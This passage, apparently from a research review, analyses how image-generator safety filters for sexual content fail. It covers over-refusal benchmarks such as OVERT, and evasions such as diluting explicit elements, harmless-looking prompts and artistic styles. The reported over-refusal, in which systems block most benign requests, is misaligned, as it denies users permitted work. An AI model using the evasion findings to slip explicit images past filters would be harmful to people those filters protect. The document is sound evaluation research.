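Take an idealized picture with one sexual element and k unrelated ones. Give each element its own arrow of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and suppose that the picture's embedding points in the direction of their sum. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum has length √(k + 1). The sexual element contributes 1 to the product of the sum with its own arrow, and the other elements contribute nothing, because they are at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the picture and the sexual concept is therefore

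1 / √(k + 1)

With only the sexual element, the similarity is 1. It falls to 0.71 with one unrelated element, 0.58 with two, 0.50 with three and 0.45 with four. The sexual element is unchanged, but it makes up a smaller part of what the embedding describes.

A harmless beach picture might score 0.50, because swimwear and bare skin are related to nudity. The threshold would then have to be below 0.45 to catch the explicit picture with four unrelated elements, but at least 0.50 to pass the beach picture. A threshold of 0.47 would get both wrong, blocking the beach picture and passing the explicit one. No threshold could get both right, because the beach picture scores higher than the explicit one and moving the threshold doesn't change that order.

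These toy numbers are not on the checker's own scale, where the thresholds are around 0.2. The elements of a real picture also differ in weight. If the sexual element counts w times as much as each of the others, the similarity becomes w / √(w² + k). With w = 2 and four other elements, that gives 0.71 instead of 0.45. So dilution is a problem mainly when the sexual content is a small part of the picture, which is also where OpenAI's first DALL·E 3 classifier did badly.

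Two studies of harmless pictures suggest that the toy model is roughly right about CLIP. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) proved that, under idealized conditions, an embedding that has to match two objects equally well must point along the sum of their arrows. They then tested the consequence on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose objects people have labelled. The more labelled objects a photograph contained, the lower its average similarity to each label. Photographs with more than about six to eight objects were no closer to their own labels than pictures of random noise were. Objects in crowded photographs also tend to be smaller and partly hidden, which may explain some of the decline.

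Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, estimated an embedding for each object, added the embeddings for the two objects in a scene, and compared the sum with CLIP's actual embedding of the picture. On one set of scenes, the sums accounted for 75% of the variation between pictures, or 84% when the estimates allowed for each object's position. A random baseline reached 47% and 53%, respectively, so part of the fit has nothing to do with what CLIP has learned. The rest is large enough to make addition a fair first approximation of how CLIP combines objects.

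Neither study used sexual pictures. The formula also assumes that the elements of a picture are at right angles to one another, which isn't exactly true of real elements. A bed or a bathroom may be slightly similar to the concept of nudity, so adding one to a picture would lower the score less than the formula predicts. For the same reason, several innocent elements can each add a little to the score and together produce a false positive.

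### The repairs proposed in 2022

Rando and colleagues suggested several remedies but tested none of them. The first was to check parts of the picture separately. In the toy model, a part that contains the sexual element and only one other scores 0.71, while the whole picture scores 0.45. A threshold of 0.60 would therefore catch that part and still pass the beach picture at 0.50. But the checker would have to divide the beach picture too, and a part that shows mostly a swimmer may score well above 0.50. Each part also adds 17 comparisons, any of which can block the picture by mistake. Checking parts therefore helps only if it raises the scores of explicit pictures more than those of harmless ones. OpenAI later used a simple form of this idea, overlapping crops, for DALL·E 3.

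The second suggestion was to retrain CLIP so that explicit content counts for more in the embedding, which means a larger w in the formula. Retraining is limited because the squares of an embedding's similarities to any set of arrows at right angles can't add up to more than 1. If a picture has five elements whose arrows are at right angles, and the embedding's similarity to the sexual one is 0.9, its similarities to the other four can't average more than about 0.22. That embedding would describe the picture poorly overall, but a filter doesn't need a good general description. It is harder to increase the weight of explicit content without also increasing that of swimwear, statues and medical drawings, and if all nudity gains weight equally, the beach picture's score rises too.

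Kang and colleagues doubt that retraining can fix CLIP's broader problems. They argue that a single embedding can't both represent the objects in a picture correctly and record which property belongs to which object. If so, a nude statue beside a clothed visitor would have the same embedding as a clothed statue beside a nude visitor, although a filter might need to pass the first picture and block the second. They propose keeping a separate embedding for each small patch of the picture and comparing all of them with the words. Uselis and colleagues dispute this limit. They trained small models from scratch on artificial scenes, and with enough varied examples the models learned to match properties to objects, even in combinations absent from the training data. Their result shows that the failure isn't inevitable, but CLIP, which the checker uses, still has it.

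A third remedy was to add a prompt filter, as OpenAI had done for DALL·E 2. But CLIP's text embeddings have the same dilution problem as its image embeddings. In tests by Uselis and colleagues, sums of object embeddings accounted for 90% to 92% of the variation in text embeddings, a better fit than for pictures. A prompt filter that compares one CLIP text embedding with a list of concepts would therefore share the checker's weakness. A word list or a language model that reads the whole prompt would avoid this particular weakness.

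Rando and colleagues expected curating the training images, so that the generator learns less sexual content, to work better than any filter on its output. Filters on downloadable models are also limited because whoever runs the model controls the filter. Stable Diffusion's developers accepted the main criticism and acknowledged that the checker was far from perfect.

### Where the checker is still in use

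The checker stayed in use longer than the model it was made for. The history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022), the original repository, shows that the weights were uploaded on 22 August 2022 and that a model card, the missing description, was added on 25 November, with no later changes. People who download the checker from there therefore still get the embeddings and thresholds that Rando and colleagues examined.

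Later versions of Stable Diffusion did not always run the safety checker. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, users discussed how to add it themselves, and one pointed out that it wasn't made for a particular version of the generator. The checker needs only a finished picture, so it works with any generator, which has helped it spread. Hex, a package collection for the Elixir programming language, includes a *safety checker* that is a translation of the same design, with the same two groups of concepts.

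An unofficial copy of the checker, *littletry/nsfw-filter-custom*, has an adjustable threshold. It is hosted on Replicate, a site that runs AI models for a fee, and its page shows only about 1,300 runs. Users can make the ordinary tests less strict, while the special-care detection stays the same. The setting could help a shop whose swimwear pictures keep getting blocked, but it raises all the ordinary thresholds together, so it can't correct a single bad association, such as the one with Trump's name, without also letting more explicit pictures through.

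Researchers use the checker too, often to evaluate other systems. Cheng and colleagues attached it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and tested it on paired harmless and harmful prompts. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) uses it to calculate a "safety rate", the share of generated pictures that count as safe. Any explicit picture that the checker misses raises that rate, and so does any violent picture, since violence isn't among the checker's concepts. A method that adds detail to pictures could appear to make a generator safer just because the extra detail lowers the checker's scores.

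In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) judged their generated pictures with a service called Moderation API instead of the Stable Diffusion safety checker. They chose Moderation API because it agreed most closely with human labels. They counted violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures as unsafe along with sexual ones.

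## Experiments that pair benign prompts with harmful ones

A filter that blocks every request would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful prompts, so detecting overcautious filters also requires harmless prompts that look risky. The first large test of this kind for image generators was OVERT, which Cheng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It has 4,600 benign prompts and 1,785 harmful ones in nine categories, including sexual content, violence, privacy and copyright.

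### How the researchers wrote and screened the prompts

Most of the benign prompts began as questions to chatbots. WildGuardMix, a set of prompts for testing chat models, includes many harmless questions that an overcautious model might refuse, such as a request for books about the social effects of pornography. GPT-4o sorted these questions into categories, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned them into requests for pictures. Cheng and colleagues told Gemini to write prompts that were safe but likely to trigger a safety filter. For violence and discrimination, where the original questions worked badly, Gemini wrote new prompts from a template.

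Some of the resulting prompts were harmful after all, so Gemini also labelled each prompt as benign or harmful, and the researchers removed those it labelled harmful. Since Gemini was checking its own work, two of the researchers also labelled 100 prompts per category. In the sexual-content sample, Gemini had labelled 94 prompts benign, and the two researchers considered 3 of those harmful.

Many of the remaining prompts were too innocent for any filter to refuse. To remove them, the researchers gave each prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, a small model from Meta. They kept prompts in the sexual content category if Chameleon refused them at least once, but kept those in the illegal activities category only if it refused every time. The categories are therefore not equally hard, and a higher refusal rate in one of them doesn't prove that filters are worse at it. This step was also more likely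 to keep any harmful prompts that Gemini had overlooked, so the final share of mislabelled prompts may be higher than 3 in 94.

Gemini created the harmful prompts by making small changes to the prompts in OVERT-mini, a sample with 200 benign prompts per category. One benign prompt is for a stage production of Macbeth with a bloody dagger, and its harmful counterpart is for a photograph of a dagger beside a dead body. The two share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so a filter that reacts only to the subject will treat them alike. The researchers checked 200 of the harmful prompts and found that 4.5% were safe.

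### The results for sexual content

Cheng and colleagues tested five systems, counting DALL·E 3 twice because it behaved differently on the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface (API). They used FLUX1.1 Pro's strictest safety setting, added the CLIP-based checker to Stable Diffusion 3.5, and told DALL·E 3 not to rewrite the prompts. They counted an error message, a written refusal or a blacked-out image as a refusal.

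| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62% | 99.5% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT website | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL·E 3, API | 34% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Imagen 3 refused twice as many benign prompts as DALL·E 3 did through the API, with almost the same recall. With 200 prompts, a figure such as 68% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so the gap between Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro could be chance. The gap between those two and DALL·E 3 is too large to be chance. The website figure of 36.5% is less certain, because the researchers reported testing 100 prompts per category there by hand, and exactly 100 prompts can't produce 36.5%.

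Mislabelled prompts can't account for much of this over-refusal. Even if the share of harmful prompts in the benign set were three times what the audit found, it would be about 10%, far below the refusal rates of the first four systems. Three AI models that can interpret pictures also rated the generated pictures. For the benign sexual-content prompts, they rated pictures as harmful in at most 2% of cases for those four systems and 6% for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

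Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused few benign prompts because its checker blocked few images of any kind. How badly it failed on harmful prompts depends on how one judges the pictures. The three models rated 39.7% of the responses to harmful sexual-content prompts as safe, counting refusals, when given each picture with its prompt, and 90.1% when given only the picture. Either the wording of the prompt affected the ratings, or many of the pictures were objectionable only in light of the prompt. If the second is true, a checker that examines only the picture had little chance of catching those cases, and the 16.5% understates how well it recognises visibly sexual images.

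### More than one trade-off curve

Across the systems and categories, safer responses to harmful prompts went along with more refusals of benign ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean that both measures put the results in exactly the same order. It stays just under 0.9 when recalculated from the published tables without Stable Diffusion 3.5, the weakest system. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models, found a similar pattern in chat models, with a rank correlation of 0.836 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones.

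A high correlation doesn't mean, however, that the systems are equally good at telling benign requests from harmful ones. Filters that blocked requests at random would also produce a high correlation, because a filter that blocks 60% of all requests stops more harmful and more benign ones than a filter that blocks 20%.

The averages over all nine categories show that some systems separated benign prompts from harmful ones better than others on this test. Through the API, DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of benign prompts and 57.2% of harmful ones. Imagen 3 refused 29.1% and 48.6%, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 35.9% and 54.6%. DALL·E 3 refused the fewest benign prompts and the most harmful ones of the three, which a different threshold alone can't explain.

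The sexual-content results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. False positives differ twofold at nearly equal recall, but recall close to 100% leaves too few misses to compare. In the earlier bell-curve model, with the average scores 2.5 apart, a threshold that blocks 34% of permitted prompts misses 1.8% of forbidden ones, and a threshold that blocks 68% misses about 0.15%. In a test with 200 harmful prompts, that means three or four misses at the first threshold and probably none at the second. DALL·E 3 missed three through the API, and Imagen 3 missed none.

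For sexual content, Imagen 3 may have had a filter of about the same quality as DALL·E 3's, but with a lower threshold for blocking. If so, the lower threshold blocked about 3 more of the 200 harmful prompts and 68 more of the 200 benign ones. A different threshold wouldn't explain Stable Diffusion 3.5's results. It blocked 7.5% of benign prompts and 16.5% of harmful ones, while a filter as good as the other two would have caught about 86% of harmful prompts at the same benign block rate.

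### What sets off a wrongful block

Cheng and colleagues attribute many of the wrongful refusals to filters that flag sensitive words regardless of context. DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro refused a benign prompt for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it.

Filters sometimes seem to block a whole subject, whether or not the prompt is harmful. On the ChatGPT website, DALL·E 3 refused about 90% of benign privacy prompts and about 94% of harmful ones. Through the API, it refused only 7.5% of the benign prompts about individuals' privacy and 22% of those about organisations. The researchers suspect that OpenAI applied a stricter policy on the website because of its broader audience.

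FLUX1.1 Pro showed a different pattern, refusing 86.5% of benign violence prompts but only 3% of benign copyright prompts. This is consistent with a filter that checks the finished image. Stage blood looks much like real blood, but a picture of a famous character doesn't show whether its use is lawful. An image filter can therefore be far too strict on subjects with an obvious appearance and far too lenient on others.

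In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro and the ChatGPT website refused a higher share of benign prompts than harmful ones (72.5% against 58.4%, and 74% against 67%). Cheng and colleagues see this as a possible sign of critical flaws. But how the test was built may partly explain the result. Chameleon had refused every benign prompt in this category eight times out of eight, while the harmful counterparts didn't have to meet that condition.

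A service can also refuse a harmless prompt because of an earlier request in the same conversation. *The Violation State* (2026) tested harmless image requests in a chat service, both with and without an earlier request that broke the rules. The service refused 116 of 120 requests in conversations with a violation and none of 40 in conversations without one. It refused to draw a coffee cup in all 30 conversations with a violation. The violation concerned copyright, so the size of the effect may differ for sexual content. Researchers measuring over-refusal still need to start a new conversation for each prompt, because one refusal may otherwise cause the next.

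Refusal rates also vary by language and country, at least for political images. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts about China written in simplified Chinese, but under 17% of those for English-speaking countries. OpenAI's newer GPT-Image refused less often overall.

### Rewriting the benign prompts

Cheng and colleagues tested whether rewording benign prompts would prevent wrongful blocks. They had Gemini rewrite the prompts to make them safer while keeping their meaning, and people then judged whether it had succeeded. The refusal rate for benign sexual-content prompts fell from 68% to 50.5% for Imagen 3, from 62% to 41.9% for FLUX1.1 Pro, and from 36.5% to 7% on the ChatGPT website. But only 66.2% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Rewrites that stated a harmless purpose,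 such as education, generally kept the meaning, while those that replaced the sensitive terms often changed it.

The rewrites that lost their meaning roughly cancel the gain in accepted prompts. Imagen 3 accepted 32% of these prompts in their original form and 49.5% after rewriting. If 66.2% of the accepted rewrites kept their meaning, only about 33% of the original requests would have produced the picture the user wanted. The same calculation gives 38% before and after rewriting for FLUX1.1 Pro, and 63.5% before and 62% after for the ChatGPT website. It assumes that the systems accepted faithful and unfaithful rewrites equally often. They probably accepted the unfaithful ones more often, in which case rewriting left users slightly worse off. A service could avoid some of this loss by rewriting only the prompts its filter has already refused.

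For illegal activities, wording affected refusals even when the meaning stayed the same. Rewriting the prompts cut refusals on the ChatGPT website from 74% to 3%, and 44% of the rewrites were faithful to the original meaning. Even if the site had initially refused every prompt that was rewritten unfaithfully (56%), it must also have refused another 18% of the prompts, which were rewritten faithfully. At most 3% were still refused after rewriting, so at least 15% of the prompts went from refused to accepted with their meaning unchanged.

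A filter that is sensitive to wording blocks harmless requests because of how people phrase them, and it can pass harmful ones for the same reason.

### Why ordinary users would see fewer refusals

OVERT's refusal rates are much higher than those ordinary users would experience, because a language model wrote the prompts to provoke refusals and they were then selected by whether Chameleon refused them. Imagen 3 refused 68% of these deliberately difficult prompts, so that rate can't be multiplied by a service's traffic to estimate the number of wrongful blocks. The comparison between systems is more reliable, since all of them were tested on prompts from the same set and none of them was used to select those prompts.

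Imagen 3 also refused 72% of the sexual-content prompts when the researchers used the same method on OR-Bench, another collection of chatbot prompts, so its high rate doesn't depend on one source of questions. But both sets come from questions to chatbots, and the published examples concern information about sex more than swimwear, lingerie or nudes in art. OVERT may therefore be a poor guide to the problems of a clothing shop or a painter.

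OVERT also applies one policy to every system, whatever the company's own rules. This matters most for copyright, where OVERT treats educational use as permitted. Cheng and colleagues adapted the test to different policies on copyright, violence and illegal activities by changing the instructions to Gemini, but they did not do this for sexual content.

The harmful prompts are all plain requests, so recall of 98.5% to 100% shows that the first four systems stop people who ask openly for sexual pictures. Recall could be much lower for adversarial prompts, which the experiment did not include.

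### Tests from 2026

The systems in OVERT were current in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer generators. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, reused 1,600 of the benign prompts to test seven detectors for downloadable generators. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the team's own detector wrongly flagged 5% of the prompts, the lowest rate, and a text classifier flagged 38%, the highest. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the team's detector flagged 8%. The team had adapted the trainable detectors on 200 other OVERT prompts, which gave those detectors an advantage. The figures also pool all the categories. The team measured misses on other collections of prompts, so it isn't clear how many harmful OVERT prompts a detector with 5% false positives would catch.

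For *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI model describe pictures from the internet. They used the descriptions as the basis for 10,000 prompts covering sexual content, gore and five protected cartoon characters, along with benign prompts close to each. Sexual content is labelled from 0 to 5. Ordinary swimwear is at level 2, which counts as benign, and lingerie is at level 3, which doesn't. These labels make the policy behind each false positive unusually clear.

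A filter's error rate can depend heavily on whether the prompt or the picture is labelled. A conventional text classifier wrongly flagged 8% of the prompts labelled benign, but it flagged 35% to 47% of the prompts that produced a harmless picture when no filter was in use, depending on the generator. The gap is large because risky prompts often produce harmless pictures. Only 31% to 77% of the sexual-content prompts led to a pornographic picture. The 8% rate applies to a service that forbids the request itself, and the rate of around 40% applies to one that restricts only the pictures.

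Wang and colleagues also compared complete systems. A conventional text filter and image filter together blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of benign requests, while 97% to 99% of all requests ended safely. Their own system, which works on the generator's internal representations, was at least as safe and blocked or visibly altered only 2.6% to 4.5% of benign requests. The team didn't match the thresholds, and it trained the filters on prompts made in the same way as the test prompts, so both systems may do worse elsewhere. Even so, their system cut false positives by more than half with no loss of safety, which suggests that it separates benign from harmful requests better. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement for forged documents, dangerous instructions and other harmful images. Splitting one general safety question into narrower ones raised GPT-5.4's recall from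 62.6% to 90.8%, with no false positives among 200 benign pictures either way.

Current commercial systems differ greatly in how often they refuse. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 for 0.3%. The refused requests included neutral ones about a nationality's social outlook. The test did not cover nudity, so the ranking might differ for sexual content.

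Over-refusal also affects people who edit existing pictures. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired 660 safe and unsafe pictures with nine instructions: three neutral, three asking for a safer picture, and three with a harmful aim. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, among others. On safe pictures with a risky theme, Gemini refused about 11% of the benign edits and the OpenAI model 7%. On everyday photographs, the rates were 3.6% and 0.7%. A picture's theme can therefore trigger a refusal even when the picture and the instruction are both harmless.

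For pictures in the sexual category, Yang and colleagues reported only totals for all nine instructions. A perfect filter would allow six of the nine, or 67%, on a safe picture. The OpenAI model allowed 60.4%, so it must have refused at least 9% of the benign edits, and more if it allowed any harmful ones. Across all categories, both systems refused about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe picture safer, for example by blurring the sensitive parts.

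## Tests of filters against human judgement

To count a filter's mistakes, researchers need someone to decide which pictures it should have passed. People disagree about this, so the number of false positives depends on who labels the pictures. A painted nude, a woman breastfeeding, a swimwear photograph or a medical picture of a breast may look ordinary to one viewer and indecent to another. Some viewers may also find a woman's bare arms or uncovered hair indecent, depending on their religion.

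Two studies of nudity classifiers took nearly opposite views of art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and counted every flag as a false positive. Qu and colleagues, who built the UnsafeBench test, judged pictures by their content and intention regardless of style, so passing explicit nudity in a painted style counted as a miss. They acknowledged that it is an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe when it is art.

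Part of the disagreement comes from confusing nudity with sexual content. Most people would say a life drawing contains nudity but isn't sexual, but a body-part detector such as NudeNet measures only nudity.

An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented. If two nude portraits look alike but only one of the two adults agreed to the picture, a filter that receives only the pixels can't distinguish them at any threshold. A service would need other information, such as whether the user uploaded a photograph of a real person. None of the three datasets discussed below has a separate label for consent, so they can't show how well filters stop images made without it. Journalists' tests of clothing edits come closer to measuring this.

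### Harmless-looking prompts, explicit pictures

In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) had people label prompts and pictures separately, so the labels can show how often the prompt itself contained anything for a filter to catch. The data came from a 2023 public contest to find prompts that seem safe but produce unsafe pictures. The generators were DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, all now old, so the results are more useful for understanding prompt filters than for judging current products.

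Each contestant typed a prompt, looked at up to 12 pictures, and could submit one that seemed harmful. 88 people submitted 1,518 prompt-picture pairs. Five professional raters judged each pair, and the researchers treated a prompt or picture as safe if at least three raters called it safe. They then ran text classifiers on the prompts and image classifiers on the pictures, and counted a prompt or picture as flagged if any classifier flagged it.

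In 805 pairs, at least two raters marked the picture as sexually explicit. The table gives the text classifiers' results on the prompts from those pairs, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Raters judged the prompt unsafe | Raters judged the prompt safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Text classifiers flagged it** | 90 | 32 |
| **Text classifiers passed it** | 331 | 352 |

The prompt classifiers had a precision of 73.8% and a recall of 21.4%. The raters judged 384 of the prompts (47.7%) safe but almost 99% of the pictures unsafe, so between 46% and 48% of the pairs must have combined a safe prompt with an unsafe picture. Even a prompt filter that always agreed with the raters would have let the generator make nearly half of these explicit pictures. The image classifiers caught 99.5% of the unsafe pictures.

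Quaye and colleagues suggest that the classifiers missed 331 prompts because they overlooked clues in the context that people notice. The rating form may also have inflated this number, because raters saw the picture next to the prompt and judged the picture first. After seeing an explicit picture, they may have found a hint in wording that would otherwise have seemed innocent, while the text classifiers had only the words. If so, the true recall was higher than 21.4%, and prompt filters had no visible violation to catch in more than 48% of cases. The raters were also less accurate on prompts than on pictures, judging 82% of prompts and 92% of pictures correctly on test items with known answers.

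Precision also depends on which label is used. Nearly all of the 32 "false positives" were prompts that had produced an explicit picture. If flags are judged by the picture, at least 91% of the text classifiers' flags were correct, rather than 73.8%, but the classifiers stopped only about 15% of the explicit pictures.

### How the choice of cases shapes the rates

The contest's scoring rules strongly affected these figures. Contestants earned points for each rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, so they had little reason to submit an openly sexual request or a harmless picture. The 21.4% is therefore not an estimate of how many ordinary sexual requests a prompt filter catches. In OVERT, where the harmful prompts were plainly worded, four commercial systems refused at least 98.5% of the sexual ones, although they had other safeguards besides a prompt filter.

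The image classifiers' precision of 99.0% on the sexual pictures is almost uninformative. The raters judged 98.8% of the pictures unsafe, so a program that flagged every picture would have had a precision of 98.8%. Only about ten of the 805 pictures were safe, and the classifiers flagged about eight of them. Ten pictures are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, and the contest wasn't designed to measure one. The recall of 99.5% is more informative because it is based on about 795 unsafe pictures, but it applies to pictures that at least two people considered explicit and may be lower for borderline ones.

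The text classifiers also did poorly on the full set of 1,518 pairs, which included violence and other harms. They caught 31% of the prompts that raters judged unsafe and wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. A public classifier for inappropriate text caught 61% but wrongly flagged 48% of the safe prompts. In the bell-curve model, these results put the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts only 0.5 standard deviations apart for the first set of classifiers and 0.3 for the public one. The public classifier caught more unsafe prompts because it was stricter, and no threshold would have made either useful on these prompts. Recall also ranged from 9% to 55% depending on the kind of wording raters thought a prompt used, so a contest with a different mix of submissions would have produced a different average.

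Stable Diffusion's safety checker caught 40% of all the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged about 4% of the safe ones. Many of the unsafe pictures it missed were not sexual, and the checker covers only sexual content. But it flagged only about 430 unsafe pictures, so even if all of them were sexual, it caught at most 54% of the sexual ones. The rate for ordinary pictures could be higher, because the generators in the contest had some safety filtering of their own, which may have removed the easiest cases before contestants saw them.

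Raters agreed much more about sexual pictures than about other harms. Of the 828 pictures that at least one rater called sexually explicit, 769 (93%) received that label from three or more raters. The figure was 55% for violent pictures and 2% for stereotypes. This agreement doesn't settle the disputes over art and breastfeeding, because the contest's definition of sexually explicit included any depiction of a person "portraying nudity". The researchers illustrate their rating form with a request for a picture of a woman breastfeeding. A rater who followed the definition literally would have to call that picture sexually explicit if it showed a bare breast.

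### Real and AI-generated pictures in UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues collected pictures instead of prompts. They searched LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web pictures, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones, for 158 keywords related to unsafe content. Two members of the team labelled each of the 12,932 pictures as safe, unsafe or impossible to classify, and a third also labelled those the first two disagreed on. Dropping the pictures they couldn't classify left 10,146, of which 40% were unsafe.

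This test is harder than everyday use because even the safe pictures turned up in a search for unsafe content. But it also inflates a filter's precision, which is much higher when 40% of pictures are unsafe than when 1% are.

The labellers disagreed on somewhere between a fifth and a third of the pictures, so some of what the test counts as filter error is disagreement among people. Qu and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 if people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Their 2024 preprint reported a kappa of 0.47. With this mix of labels, chance alone would produce about 37% agreement, so that kappa would correspond to agreement on about 66% of pictures. The version published in 2025 has the same label counts but reports a kappa of 0.697 and 78% agreement. These figures cover all 11 categories of harm, and agreement on sexual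 pictures may have been better, as it was in the contest.

The team tested seven classifiers on sexual content. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Classifier | Type | Real pictures | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | nudity detector | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| NSFW_Detector | CLIP with a trained classifier | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | CLIP with fixed concepts | 0.83 | 0.73 |
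| MultiHeaded | CLIP with a trained classifier | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| InstructBLIP | general-purpose model | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| LLaVA | general-purpose model | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4V | general-purpose model | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Five classifiers did worse on AI-generated pictures than on real ones and two did better, but the average barely changed (0.76 and 0.75). NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, which were trained on real pictures, did worse on AI-generated ones, while MultiHeaded, which was trained only on AI-generated pictures, did better. Whether the test pictures resemble the training pictures seems to matter more than whether they are real.

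F1 scores from different sets of pictures are hard to compare because they depend on the share of pictures that are forbidden. A filter with 80% recall that wrongly flags 10% of permitted pictures has an F1 score of 0.84 if half the pictures are forbidden and 0.76 if a quarter are. A difference in that share between the two collections could explain much of a drop like the Stable Diffusion checker's, but not the whole pattern, since it would move every classifier's score in the same direction.

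Qu and colleagues examined sexual pictures that the nudity detector, NSFW_Detector and the Stable Diffusion checker had misclassified. Many of the missed AI-generated pictures showed nudity in an artistic style or consisted of several small pictures in a grid. The researchers then tested altered versions of real pictures and found that classifiers trained on real pictures generally made more mistakes as the style became more artistic or the grid finer. After they removed altered versions whose content had changed, only 17 original pictures remained, some violent and some sexual, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The grid result is consistent with the difficulty OpenAI's first DALL·E 3 classifier had with small offending areas. Missing nudity in an artistic style is a failure only if the policy treats a painted nude like a photograph of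 one.

GPT-4V's score depended on how much the team told it about their rules. Across all categories of harm, its F1 score was 0.61 when they asked only whether a picture was safe, 0.68 when they included their definitions, and 0.71 when they also told it to ignore its own definitions. Some of its apparent mistakes were therefore correct answers under a different rule. GPT-4V is an old model, but the same problem arises whenever a filter is tested against labels based on a policy it doesn't have.

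A filter's score on its developers' own dataset is also a poor guide to how it will do on other images. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the MultiHeaded filter had an F1 score of 0.94 on its developers' dataset but only 0.50 on the UnsafeBench test set. PerspectiveVision, which Qu and colleagues had trained on UnsafeBench, scored 0.81 on that test set and 0.50 on MultiHeaded's. These scores cover many kinds of harm, and the datasets define harm differently, so not all of the drop reflects worse recognition.

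### Women's bodies and men's bodies

In the study of WikiArt nudes, two of the three classifiers wrongly flagged a statistically significantly larger share of pictures of women than of men (p < 0.01 for one and p < 0.05 for the other). The third classifier had no significant gap. These tests don't measure how large the gap is.

Composition may explain part of the difference. The researchers found no difference in explicitness between censored and uncensored artworks, but the censored ones tended to show the body near the centre, with fewer other objects around it. This fits prompt dilution, since a body that fills more of the picture should have more influence on a CLIP-style embedding. If painters more often placed nude women alone at the centre, a classifier could flag women more often without responding to their sex. Checking this would require comparing male and female nudes with similar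 composition.

If a filter flags AI-generated pictures of women more often than those of men, the cause could be the generator instead of the filter. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran a standard detector on generated pictures of women and men because the researchers had noticed that the generators often drew women with more skin exposed. They compared flag rates by sex, race and the trait named in the prompt. But they warned that the detector may be more likely to call pictures of women sexually suggestive, citing 2023 work by Mauro and Schellmann.

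Flag rates alone can't show whether a filter is biased against pictures of women or the generator makes more explicit pictures of women. Suppose a hypothetical filter treats both sexes alike, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If 10% of the generated pictures of women and 2% of those of men are explicit, the filter flags 13.5% of the women and 6.7% of the men. The rate for women is about twice as high even though the filter is unbiased. A biased filter could produce the same flag rates from a generator that made equally explicit pictures of both sexes. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only if people label the same pictures, which lets them compare the filter's false-positive rates for women and men.

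Testing a filter against human judgement assumes that the human labels are fair. If the people who label a dataset find a woman's bare shoulders more sexual than a man's, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and a test that uses similar labels will count the biased decisions as correct. A service's written rules can have the same effect if they forbid a woman's bare chest and permit a man's. A filter that enforced such a rule accurately would flag more women, and only changing the rule could alter that.

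### Offence that depends on culture

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) covers scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but have a harmful meaning in one region. It has 10,709 prompts for such scenes, across six regions and ten kinds of harm, and 2,648 control prompts whose harm is clear without local knowledge. For each culture-specific prompt, at least one native speaker from the region confirmed that it was harmful there.

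The scores came from language models, not people. One model judged every prompt from seven points of view. For six, the researchers gave it the role of an expert on one region and a short description of that region's history, norms and taboos. For the seventh, they gave it no cultural background. The model scored each scene from 0 to 10 for how strongly it matched a named kind of harm.

On the culture-specific prompts, the judge with the right regional knowledge gave an average score of 7.74, which was 0.82 points higher than the 6.92 from the judge with no cultural background. On the controls, the overall gap was almost zero (−0.02), so regional knowledge didn't make the model harsher in general. To check that the knowledge mattered and not just the role of expert, the team gave the East Asian judge the description of Europe instead. Its average score fell from 7.67 to 7.16, below the 7.45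 that the model averaged with no description.

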